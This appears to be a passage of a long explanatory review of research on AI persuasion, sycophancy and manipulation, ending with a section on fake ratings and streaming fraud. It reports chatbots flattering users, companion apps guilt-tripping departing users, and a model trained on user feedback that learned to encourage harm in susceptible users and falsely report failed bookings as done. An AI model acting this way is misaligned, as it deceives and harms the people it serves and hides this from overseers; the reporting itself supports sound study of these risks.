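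The AI lost its lead when its messages were limited to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did about as well as coached champion debaters, with an interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 better. Its conversations were still longer, however, at 6.4 turns against 4.7. The result suggests that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write rather than from a better style of argument. The advantage might be smaller in speech, where words can't be delivered as quickly, but the study did not test this.

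The researchers also tested whether people would act, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either the AI or a canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Linch (2026) considers this result overstated in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations. The canvassers were also working by text, with copying and pasting disabled. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

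### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Policy opinions may be easier to change than votes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested candidate preferences in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, participants talked to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates, and these conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. Here too, the AI seemed to persuade people with relevant facts and evidence.

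Chen and colleagues point out that Lin's team took its figures for advertisements from earlier experiments with other participants. In their own study, people in the same survey either watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds or talked with a chatbot. The video raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The researchers planned a second comparison, on the minimum wage, but the video displayed as a blank page, so they adjusted an earlier estimate and used that instead. The chatbots again had the larger effect, 13.6 points to 5.9. Conversation therefore persuades more than an advertisement per person reached, but it takes far more of that person's time.

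### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Persuasive chatbots are more of a worry if they can also persuade people of false conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether they can in a study of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Fact-checks classified 91% of the theories as false.

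| Model and instructions | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | When arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

On average, promoting a theory worked as well as debunking it, and OpenAI's standard safeguards for GPT-4o made no clear difference. Participants rated the promoter's arguments as stronger. But very large changes were more common after debunking, which moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% after promotion.

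Telling the model to be accurate cut the promoting effect by about two-thirds and left debunking roughly as effective as before. In 15% of the promoting conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all, and often it argued against it as it presented the facts. This appears to differ from the earlier finding that false claims do not add to persuasion. The likely reason is that both sides of an ordinary policy dispute can find plenty of true facts, while someone defending a false theory soon runs short of them.

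Accurate claims can still mislead. Promotion raised belief by 5 to 12 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The model could pick suggestive facts and leave out their context, so a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little to correct. Someone who lists real plane crashes to frighten a friend out of flying misleads in the same way.

Newer models responded very differently when told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, but most had not done so.

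Two further results are encouraging. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level, but it followed immediately, and people misled in ordinary life seldom get a correction so soon. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. After debunking, the proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting their theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion, there was no statistically significant rise with any of the models, although people's private beliefs had changed. They may have been wary of publicly sharing something they were unsure of.

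### From the laboratory to an election

These experiments show that chatbots can change opinions once a conversation has begun. To conclude that they can change an election, or public opinion at large, one needs at least three more premises:

1. Many people will have persuasive conversations with chatbots when nobody pays them to.
2. The effects will last until people act on them.
3. Rival persuaders will not cancel each other out.

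The best test of the first premise is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It was to argue in only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without those instructions. The remaining 632 also used it without them, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income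 at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Where a person in 50th place out of 100 would end up | 51st | 64th |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The hidden effect was barely statistically significant on the main scale and was not statistically significant for support for the monthly payment. The weekly surveys showed no evidence that it grew over time.

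After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered one of the hidden messages, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. The team had chosen basic income because it is relevant to jobs, money and automation, and because few Americans have firm views on it. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

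Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people whom the chatbot did reach. The sentences naming basic income were an aside in a discussion of something else, and came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

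The models were able to persuade people in a separate test, where single conversations about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar hidden instructions to favour it, views moved by 0.17 standard deviations. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't prevent persuasion, which works much better when the person is already discussing the subject.

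The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes afterwards, while many of the hidden messages were weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as in the 2025 experiments, where 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, which is still four times the hidden effect.

Users who received hidden persuasion were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, by 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, although their use did not fall detectably during the study. A company could make its chatbot push harder, but people would then notice more easily. In May 2025, X's chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and newspapers soon reported it.

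Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions mild and did not train a model to persuade, as a company could. They also did not test a chatbot that gives slanted answers to people who raise politics themselves. Political questions are a small part of chatbot use. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But the total number of conversations is so large that this small share may still include many voters, and a slanted answer would reach them while they were deciding. However, they are probably more politically engaged than most people and harder to persuade.

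### Chatbots in the 2026 midterm campaigns

Campaigns can raise subjects with voters themselves. In the autumn of 2026, a growing number of US campaigns used AI chatbots to text with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The chatbots, which the campaigns loaded with approved material, could hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

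Campaign chatbots can have difficulty getting voters to reply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign's report that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbots, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If a campaign against the bridge tax texted 10,000 people in Dana's town and got the same response rate, about 170 would reply. If each conversation worked as well as the open one about basic income, the campaign would win about 36 votes (170 × 0.21). If 40% of the effect lasted until the vote, it would win about 14, which would be enough only in a very close contest.

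Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful for a campaign but not revolutionary.

Tadepalli goes further, saying that laboratory results do not translate into real-world persuasion. He notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had produced a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence campaigns that used its models. None of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations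 spread, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

This is good evidence against an overwhelming effect. It is weaker evidence against smaller ones, because an election result has too many causes for anyone to detect a shift of about a point. Advertisements made with AI are also still one-way, so their failure is weak evidence about conversation. The reply rate is more relevant, but it comes from one campaign in the first elections where the method spread.

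Some evidence of persuasion comes from outside paid surveys. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts seem to have done better than about 98% of human users. They also lied about who they were, for instance by posing as a trauma counsellor, which is one reason the experiment drew heavy criticism. The result shows that chatbots can succeed in places where people have come to argue. It does not contradict Simon, because people who visit such a forum have already given their attention.

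### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, more than a third of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the study with debaters and canvassers in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect.

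The second premise is therefore true for some weeks and mostly false after a year. A campaign would do best to start its conversations shortly before a vote, or to repeat them. It is not yet known whether repeated full-length conversations have a cumulative effect. The weekly surveys on basic income found none, but their messages were brief asides.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an online essay, argues that persuasion depends more on time spent with someone than on skill. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisements do, because people spend so much time with them. An AI with ordinary powers of persuasion could therefore have a large effect on someone who talks to it for hours a day. The field experiment is some evidence against this, since its participants used the chatbot for three months and grew to trust it more during the first four weeks. But they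 used it to plan trips and look things up, and few people treat an assistant like that as a partner.

### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

If a chatbot can argue equally well for and against a claim, opposing campaigns might neutralise each other. The conspiracy experiments partly support this, since promotion and debunking were about equally strong and a correction could reverse a false belief. They also suggest that debunkers would have an advantage in what people choose to share. But arguments cancel out only if the same people hear both, and the two sides seldom have equal resources, as with the lopsided spending on AI advertisements in the midterms. On many questions, such as an obscure rule that affects one industry, only one side may be organised.

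Even with equal access to the technology, campaigns might all depend on the same few models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies supplying those models could then tilt contests by deciding which positions the models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could help small charities and local groups compete with richer opponents. Which of these happens depends more on who controls and pays for the models than on how persuasive they are.

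### Persuasion aimed at a few people

The sceptical arguments concern mass opinion, but someone who wants a particular decision may need to convince very few people. If Dana's council has seven members, four of them can approve the bridge tax. A persuader could study those four, approach them repeatedly, and work on their colleagues and constituents as well. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another online essay, describes an AI system running this kind of campaign, and notes that the AI might also influence most of the information its target sees. The essay argues that the truth probably would not win out then, and that a second AI arguing the other side probably would not reliably expose the first one's lies.

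None of the experiments described here tested such a campaign, so its likely success is a matter of judgment. Personalization added little and the effects of single conversations faded, which suggest it would be less likely to work. But those findings are averages over strangers who had nothing at stake and talked for about ten minutes. A council member might be harder to persuade because the decision matters to her and she has advisers to consult, but she might also be easier to reach because reading residents' arguments and replying to them is part of her job.

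## Chatbots that flatter and pressure their users

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued for a position because researchers had told them to. A chatbot can also learn to manipulate people without being told to, if its training rewards it for pleasing them. The best-documented result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

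### How approval becomes a reward

To train a chatbot on human feedback, developers usually fit a second model to people's ratings. This reward model predicts how much people would like an answer, and training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The score doesn't distinguish an answer that people liked because it helped them from one they liked because it flattered them.

Suppose Dana has shouted at a neighbour about the bridge tax and asks a chatbot whether she was in the wrong. Suppose also that 70% of people in her position would give a thumbs up to "You had every right to be angry", and 55% to "You may owe him an apology". The first answer gets more reward, so training makes answers like it more common. The neighbour doesn't rate the answers, and Dana gives her rating within a minute of reading, although she might be grateful for the second answer a week later.

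*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why ratings can reward bad behaviour. People like to hear that they are right, they rate answers before seeing the consequences, and they cannot see everything the chatbot did. A few may also reward bad behaviour on purpose. Paid raters share some of these weaknesses, but a chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer. A chatbot can learn a good deal about a user during a conversation, so training on users' own ratings can reward it for treating different people differently.

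### A model that learned whom to mislead

Williams and colleagues tested this possibility with simulated users. Each round of training had four steps:

1. A simulated user brings a problem from one of four settings. The user might confess a temptation to a chatbot therapist, ask whether to try something risky such as smoking, ask a political question, or want help with a booking.
2. The chatbot replies. In the main experiments it was Llama 3 8B, a small open model that had already had safety training.
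3. A language model playing the user rates the conversation. Especially good ratings become a thumbs up and especially bad ones a thumbs down.
4. Training makes replies with a thumbs up more likely and replies with a thumbs down less likely. The updated chatbot then goes into the next round.

When all the simulated users were susceptible, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use, and the political one agreed with even the most extreme views. In the booking setting, the tool returned an error the user could not see. The chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through, or to discourage the user from travelling, for instance by asking whether New York was a good idea in this weather.

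Many real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers next made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving well with everyone else.

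A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a thumbs up counts as +1 and a thumbs down as −1, and that 98 of 100 users reward sound advice and penalize harmful encouragement, while the other two do the opposite. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice scores 98 − 2 = 96, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement scores 2 − 98 = −96. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards scores 100. That is only 4 points more than the honest chatbot, so a developer watching average satisfaction would see a slight improvement and no sign of trouble.

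Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the problem either. The harmful models often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference at all. Williams and colleagues compare its behaviour to a backdoor, which appears only when a particular trigger is present, although nobody planted this one.

Two attempted remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up to three-quarters of the data. The examples did improve the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked somewhat better. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to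 detect.

The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many such users exist, because the researchers decided how the simulated users rated replies. The background notes probably also made susceptible users easier to recognise than in an ordinary conversation, although the result held when the notes did not call them gullible.

### Training on real people's approval

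Meta has since trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts when users of the company's chatbot will mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. They then trained the chatbot to earn hearts as well as high scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a version trained with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than a version trained with no weight on hearts, and a version with a heavy weight received 28% more.

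Helpfulness and safety scores fell as the heart score rose. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, and too much emphasis on hearts made it repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so these lines were apparently an easy way to collect hearts. This is far milder than encouraging drug use, but it is the same kind of failure, because the replies earned more reward without helping anyone more. The live test covered at least a million prompts for each version, and an average over that many could easily hide harm to a few users.

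OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more serious failure, an update to the model GPT-4o that reached all ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought each change might have contributed.

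OpenAI had some warning before the launch. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a small trial liked it. The trial was a weak safeguard because it measured users' approval, which the training had just rewarded. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

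A study of real conversations suggests that some users reward replies that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some of these, the chatbot validated elaborate stories of persecution. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

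About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. This is well below the 2% in the simulations, though a share of conversations is not the same as a share of users. Williams and colleagues also saw little sign that targeting would stop at smaller fractions. The Claude study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what happens next. It did find users who had sent messages written by the chatbot and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

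### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models approved of users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer ones have since replaced, so the figures may not describe current chatbots.

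Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such approval. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the forum and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the effect of the flattering version, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

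| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like style | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because their views were already firm. Neither a warm style nor the label significantly affected these two outcomes, so telling Dana that her adviser is an AI would probably not protect her. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated its replies 9% higher in quality.

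In the imagined quarrels, however, the comparison reply told people that they were wrong, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them more stubborn. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, avoided this problem by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not lead people to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng measured different outcomes, so the studies do not contradict each other, but the result suggests that the choice of comparison matters a great deal.

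Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used no chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's users ended up less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral chatbot's users, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. This difference of 0.20 standard deviations is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The sycophantic chatbot's users did not spend less time with other people, but their preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker.

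One explanation is that the chatbot raised people's expectations. People felt better understood by those close to them than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The effects are small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they would grow or fade.

People seem to notice when a chatbot flatters them, and many like it anyway. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbot styles, including a sycophantic one and a challenging one, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, who mostly said that it understood them best or was the easiest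 to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these chatbots reply when a user tries to leave. A simulated user exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times in each of six popular apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or implied that the companion would suffer, and others hinted at something worth staying for.

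The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. This fits the idea that commercial incentives cause the behaviour, but one app is weak evidence. The audit also cannot show whether the companies designed these replies, whether training on engagement produced them, or whether the models were imitating clingy characters from fiction.

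The researchers then tested whether such replies work. After a 15-minute chat with a companion called Jessie, 1,161 adults sent a goodbye and received one of six responses. They were free to leave at once.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average further time, in seconds | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye (control) | 16 | 0.23 |
| She exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.93 |
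| The user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| The user owes her an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| She grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| She has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. Guilt did not explain the effect, even for the messages that seemed designed to cause it, and neither did enjoyment. The strongest reply worked through curiosity. Some of the extra messages came from people who were angry and wrote back to object, and many other people stayed to be polite. In 75% of the conversations that continued, the user said again that they wanted to leave.

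A chatbot may be unable to make people feel very guilty after only 15 minutes of conversation. The experiment did not include people who had talked to the same companion every night for a year, and they might respond differently. A follow-up found that the curiosity message worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but it did not test the guilt-laden messages.

Companies have some reason to avoid the cruder tactics. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the needy message and 74 after the grabbed arm. After the curiosity message it was 43, about the same as after the neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic was also one of the least likely to make people want to quit the app, so a company that watched only its own figures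 would have little reason to drop it.

### How often chatbots manipulate, and how well it works

Manipulative propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Efficacy is how much a conversation changes people's beliefs or actions. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants stated a view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, learned more about it, and then stated their view again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

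- **Told to manipulate.** The model had a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Hidden goal only.** The model had the same kind of goal but no instruction to use the tactics, and it was not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Cards.** Participants read a set of one-sided cards and did not talk to a model.

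An AI judge then searched the model's replies on public policy for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group or opponent, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Conversations lasted at least five turns. If tactics occurred independently in each reply, about 84% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one with the instructions and 37% with only the hidden goal (1 − 0.697⁵ and 1 − 0.912⁵).

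As mentioned earlier, more tactics did not reliably produce more success. The table gives the results for each topic.

| Topic | Compared with the cards | Effect of telling the model to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both changed more beliefs and led more people to stake a bonus on their investment choice | More people strengthened a belief they already held, but no more reversed one |
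| Health | The hidden-goal version strengthened fewer beliefs | More people reversed a belief |

The health result was the opposite of the others. People whose first preference matched the model's goal, or who had no preference, were less likely to move further towards the goal after talking with the hidden-goal model than after reading the cards. The health cards seem to have been unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were presented as reviews by people who had tried the supplements. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health, which may be due to its safety training.

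People changed their minds less often in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it attacked opponents or tried to make people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. The chatbot may, for instance, have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country does not reliably predict results in another.

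The comparison with the cards measures the combined effect of fair and manipulative persuasion in a one-sided conversation. Only the comparison between the two versions of the model comes close to isolating the manipulative tactics, and it showed few differences. Much of the model's influence may therefore have come from ordinary argument, as in the experiments on political persuasion.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when the hidden goal was clearly harmful. They asked 233 people to help an imaginary user either with purchases or with emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with GPT-4o for at least ten turns. A neutral version of the model tried to help, while a manipulative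 version was instructed to push one harmful option. A third version had the same instructions and a list of established psychological tactics.

In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative version. With the neutral version, the share was 28.3% according to the paper's results section and 35.8% according to its abstract. In the emotional problems, the shares were about 42% with both manipulative versions and 12.8% with the neutral one. The list of tactics had no detectable effect on how often people switched. At least three-quarters of participants still called the manipulative versions helpful, although in the financial problems 13% to 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked.

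### What invented stakes and AI judges can measure

The funds, supplements and campaign groups in the DeepMind studies did not exist, but participants did not know this when they chose whether to give up part of a bonus, such as $3 in the US policy study. Their choices are therefore better evidence than stated opinions of what people will do with a few dollars, but little evidence of what they would do with their life savings. Sabour's participants had even less at stake because they were choosing for an imaginary person.

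Invented stakes can bias the results in either direction. People have no earlier opinion of an unknown fund, and DeepMind's participants could not leave the browser window to look things up, so they may have been easier to sway than real investors. But a real manipulator could try to influence someone for months and seek out vulnerable people, whom Sabour and colleagues excluded for ethical reasons. The sycophancy experiments were more realistic because they used people's own quarrels, but they measured people's intentions, not whether anyone apologised.

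AI judges can apply the same definitions to every reply in a large study, which helps researchers compare two versions of a model. Akbulut and colleagues used theirs only for public policy, where they had compared its verdicts with thousands of human ratings. Judges are less reliable when manipulation is subtle. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, AI judges detected open encouragement of harm but often missed the quiet steering in the booking and advice settings. A judge that has only the conversation may also be unable to determine whether an appeal to fear is unfair, because that depends on how serious the actual danger is.

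A judge may even favour the kind of reply it is supposed to flag. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave higher scores to those with more potential to distort a user's judgment. Results from simulated users also call for caution. Akbulut and colleagues also ran their policy conversations with simulated participants, and the model used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real people. The simulated users in the 2024 training experiment and the companion-app audit could have inflated those results in the same way.

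### What developers have changed

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or problems with personality, even when trials with users looked good. Google DeepMind published results from its manipulation studies when it released Gemini 3 Pro. Han and colleagues recommend considering predicted hearts only alongside separate tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

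Developers have also come to rely less on ratings. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes examples generated from a written description of how the model should behave, although human feedback is still central. Outsiders can't easily tell how well these measures work. In the conversations that Claude's users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk of distortion appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be a change in the models, in the people who gave ratings or in how much they trusted the chatbot.

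Letting users choose a chatbot's personality would not solve the problem, since more than half of the people in Ibrahim's experiment chose the flattering one. A developer that wants to reduce sycophancy may have to give many customers a chatbot they like less, at least at first.

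## False ratings, fake accounts and other attacks on ranking systems

Real people gave the thumbs up that trained chatbots to flatter their users, but ranking systems also learn from ratings, clicks and replies that somebody has faked. In the data, a fake rating looks just like an honest one.

If the owner of a restaurant with 40 honest ratings averaging 3.5 stars adds ten fake five-star ratings, the total rises from 40 × 3.5 = 140 stars to 190, and the average rises from 3.5 to 190/50 = 3.8. If the town's restaurants have similar averages, that could move this one from the middle of the list to near the top.

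A platform could rank by the median instead, the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted. Suppose the honest ratings are 4 ones, 4 twos, 10 threes, 12 fours and 10 fives. Their median is 4, and it stays 4 after the owner adds the ten fakes. He would need 21 fakes to raise it to 5. But this protection depends on how the honest ratings are spread. If 20 people gave three stars and 20 gave four, the ten fakes would raise the median from 3.5 to 4, more than they would raise the average.

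The median also discards information. If the ten people who gave three stars had instead got food poisoning and given one star, the average would fall to 3.0 but the median would stay at 4. Most medians on a five-star scale are also whole numbers, so many restaurants would tie. A platform may therefore prefer to keep the average and look for fake ratings.

### Fake profiles and how platforms find them

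Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what each person will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Suppose a recommender predicts Dana's rating of a new crime novel by averaging the ratings of the five users whose past ratings are closest to hers. They gave it 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, so the prediction is 3. The novel's publicist then creates accounts that give the new book five stars and rate famous crime novels much as most crime readers do. If three of these accounts are now among Dana's five closest matches and the other two matches gave the book 3, her predicted rating rises to (5 + 5 + 5 + 3 + 3)/5 = 4.2.

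The ordinary ratings in a fake profile are meant to make it resemble the readers the publicist wants to reach. A few well-matched accounts can change those readers' recommendations more than they could change an average over thousands of readers. The same profiles could also push a rival's book down in the recommendations by giving it one star.

Platforms detect fraud by looking for patterns that honest users rarely produce, such as accounts that opened in the same week, rated the same books and disagree with everybody else about one title. They can delete those accounts' ratings, give new accounts less weight or count only confirmed buyers. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that detectors of coordinated accounts generally search for activity too similar to be independent. They also warn that genuine grassroots activity can look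 coordinated because it often comes in bursts. A filter strict enough to catch a publicist's fake accounts might also remove the ratings of a book club whose members joined the site together after a festival.

### Streaming fraud

Attackers can avoid a suspicious pattern by spreading fake activity across many accounts and items. Michael Smith, a North Carolina man, collected more than $8 million in music royalties by having software play songs on streaming services. Smith used up to 10,000 fake accounts at a time (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*). According to The Washington Times (2026), he also used AI to create hundreds of thousands of songs, because the services would have noticed an implausible number of plays of one song.

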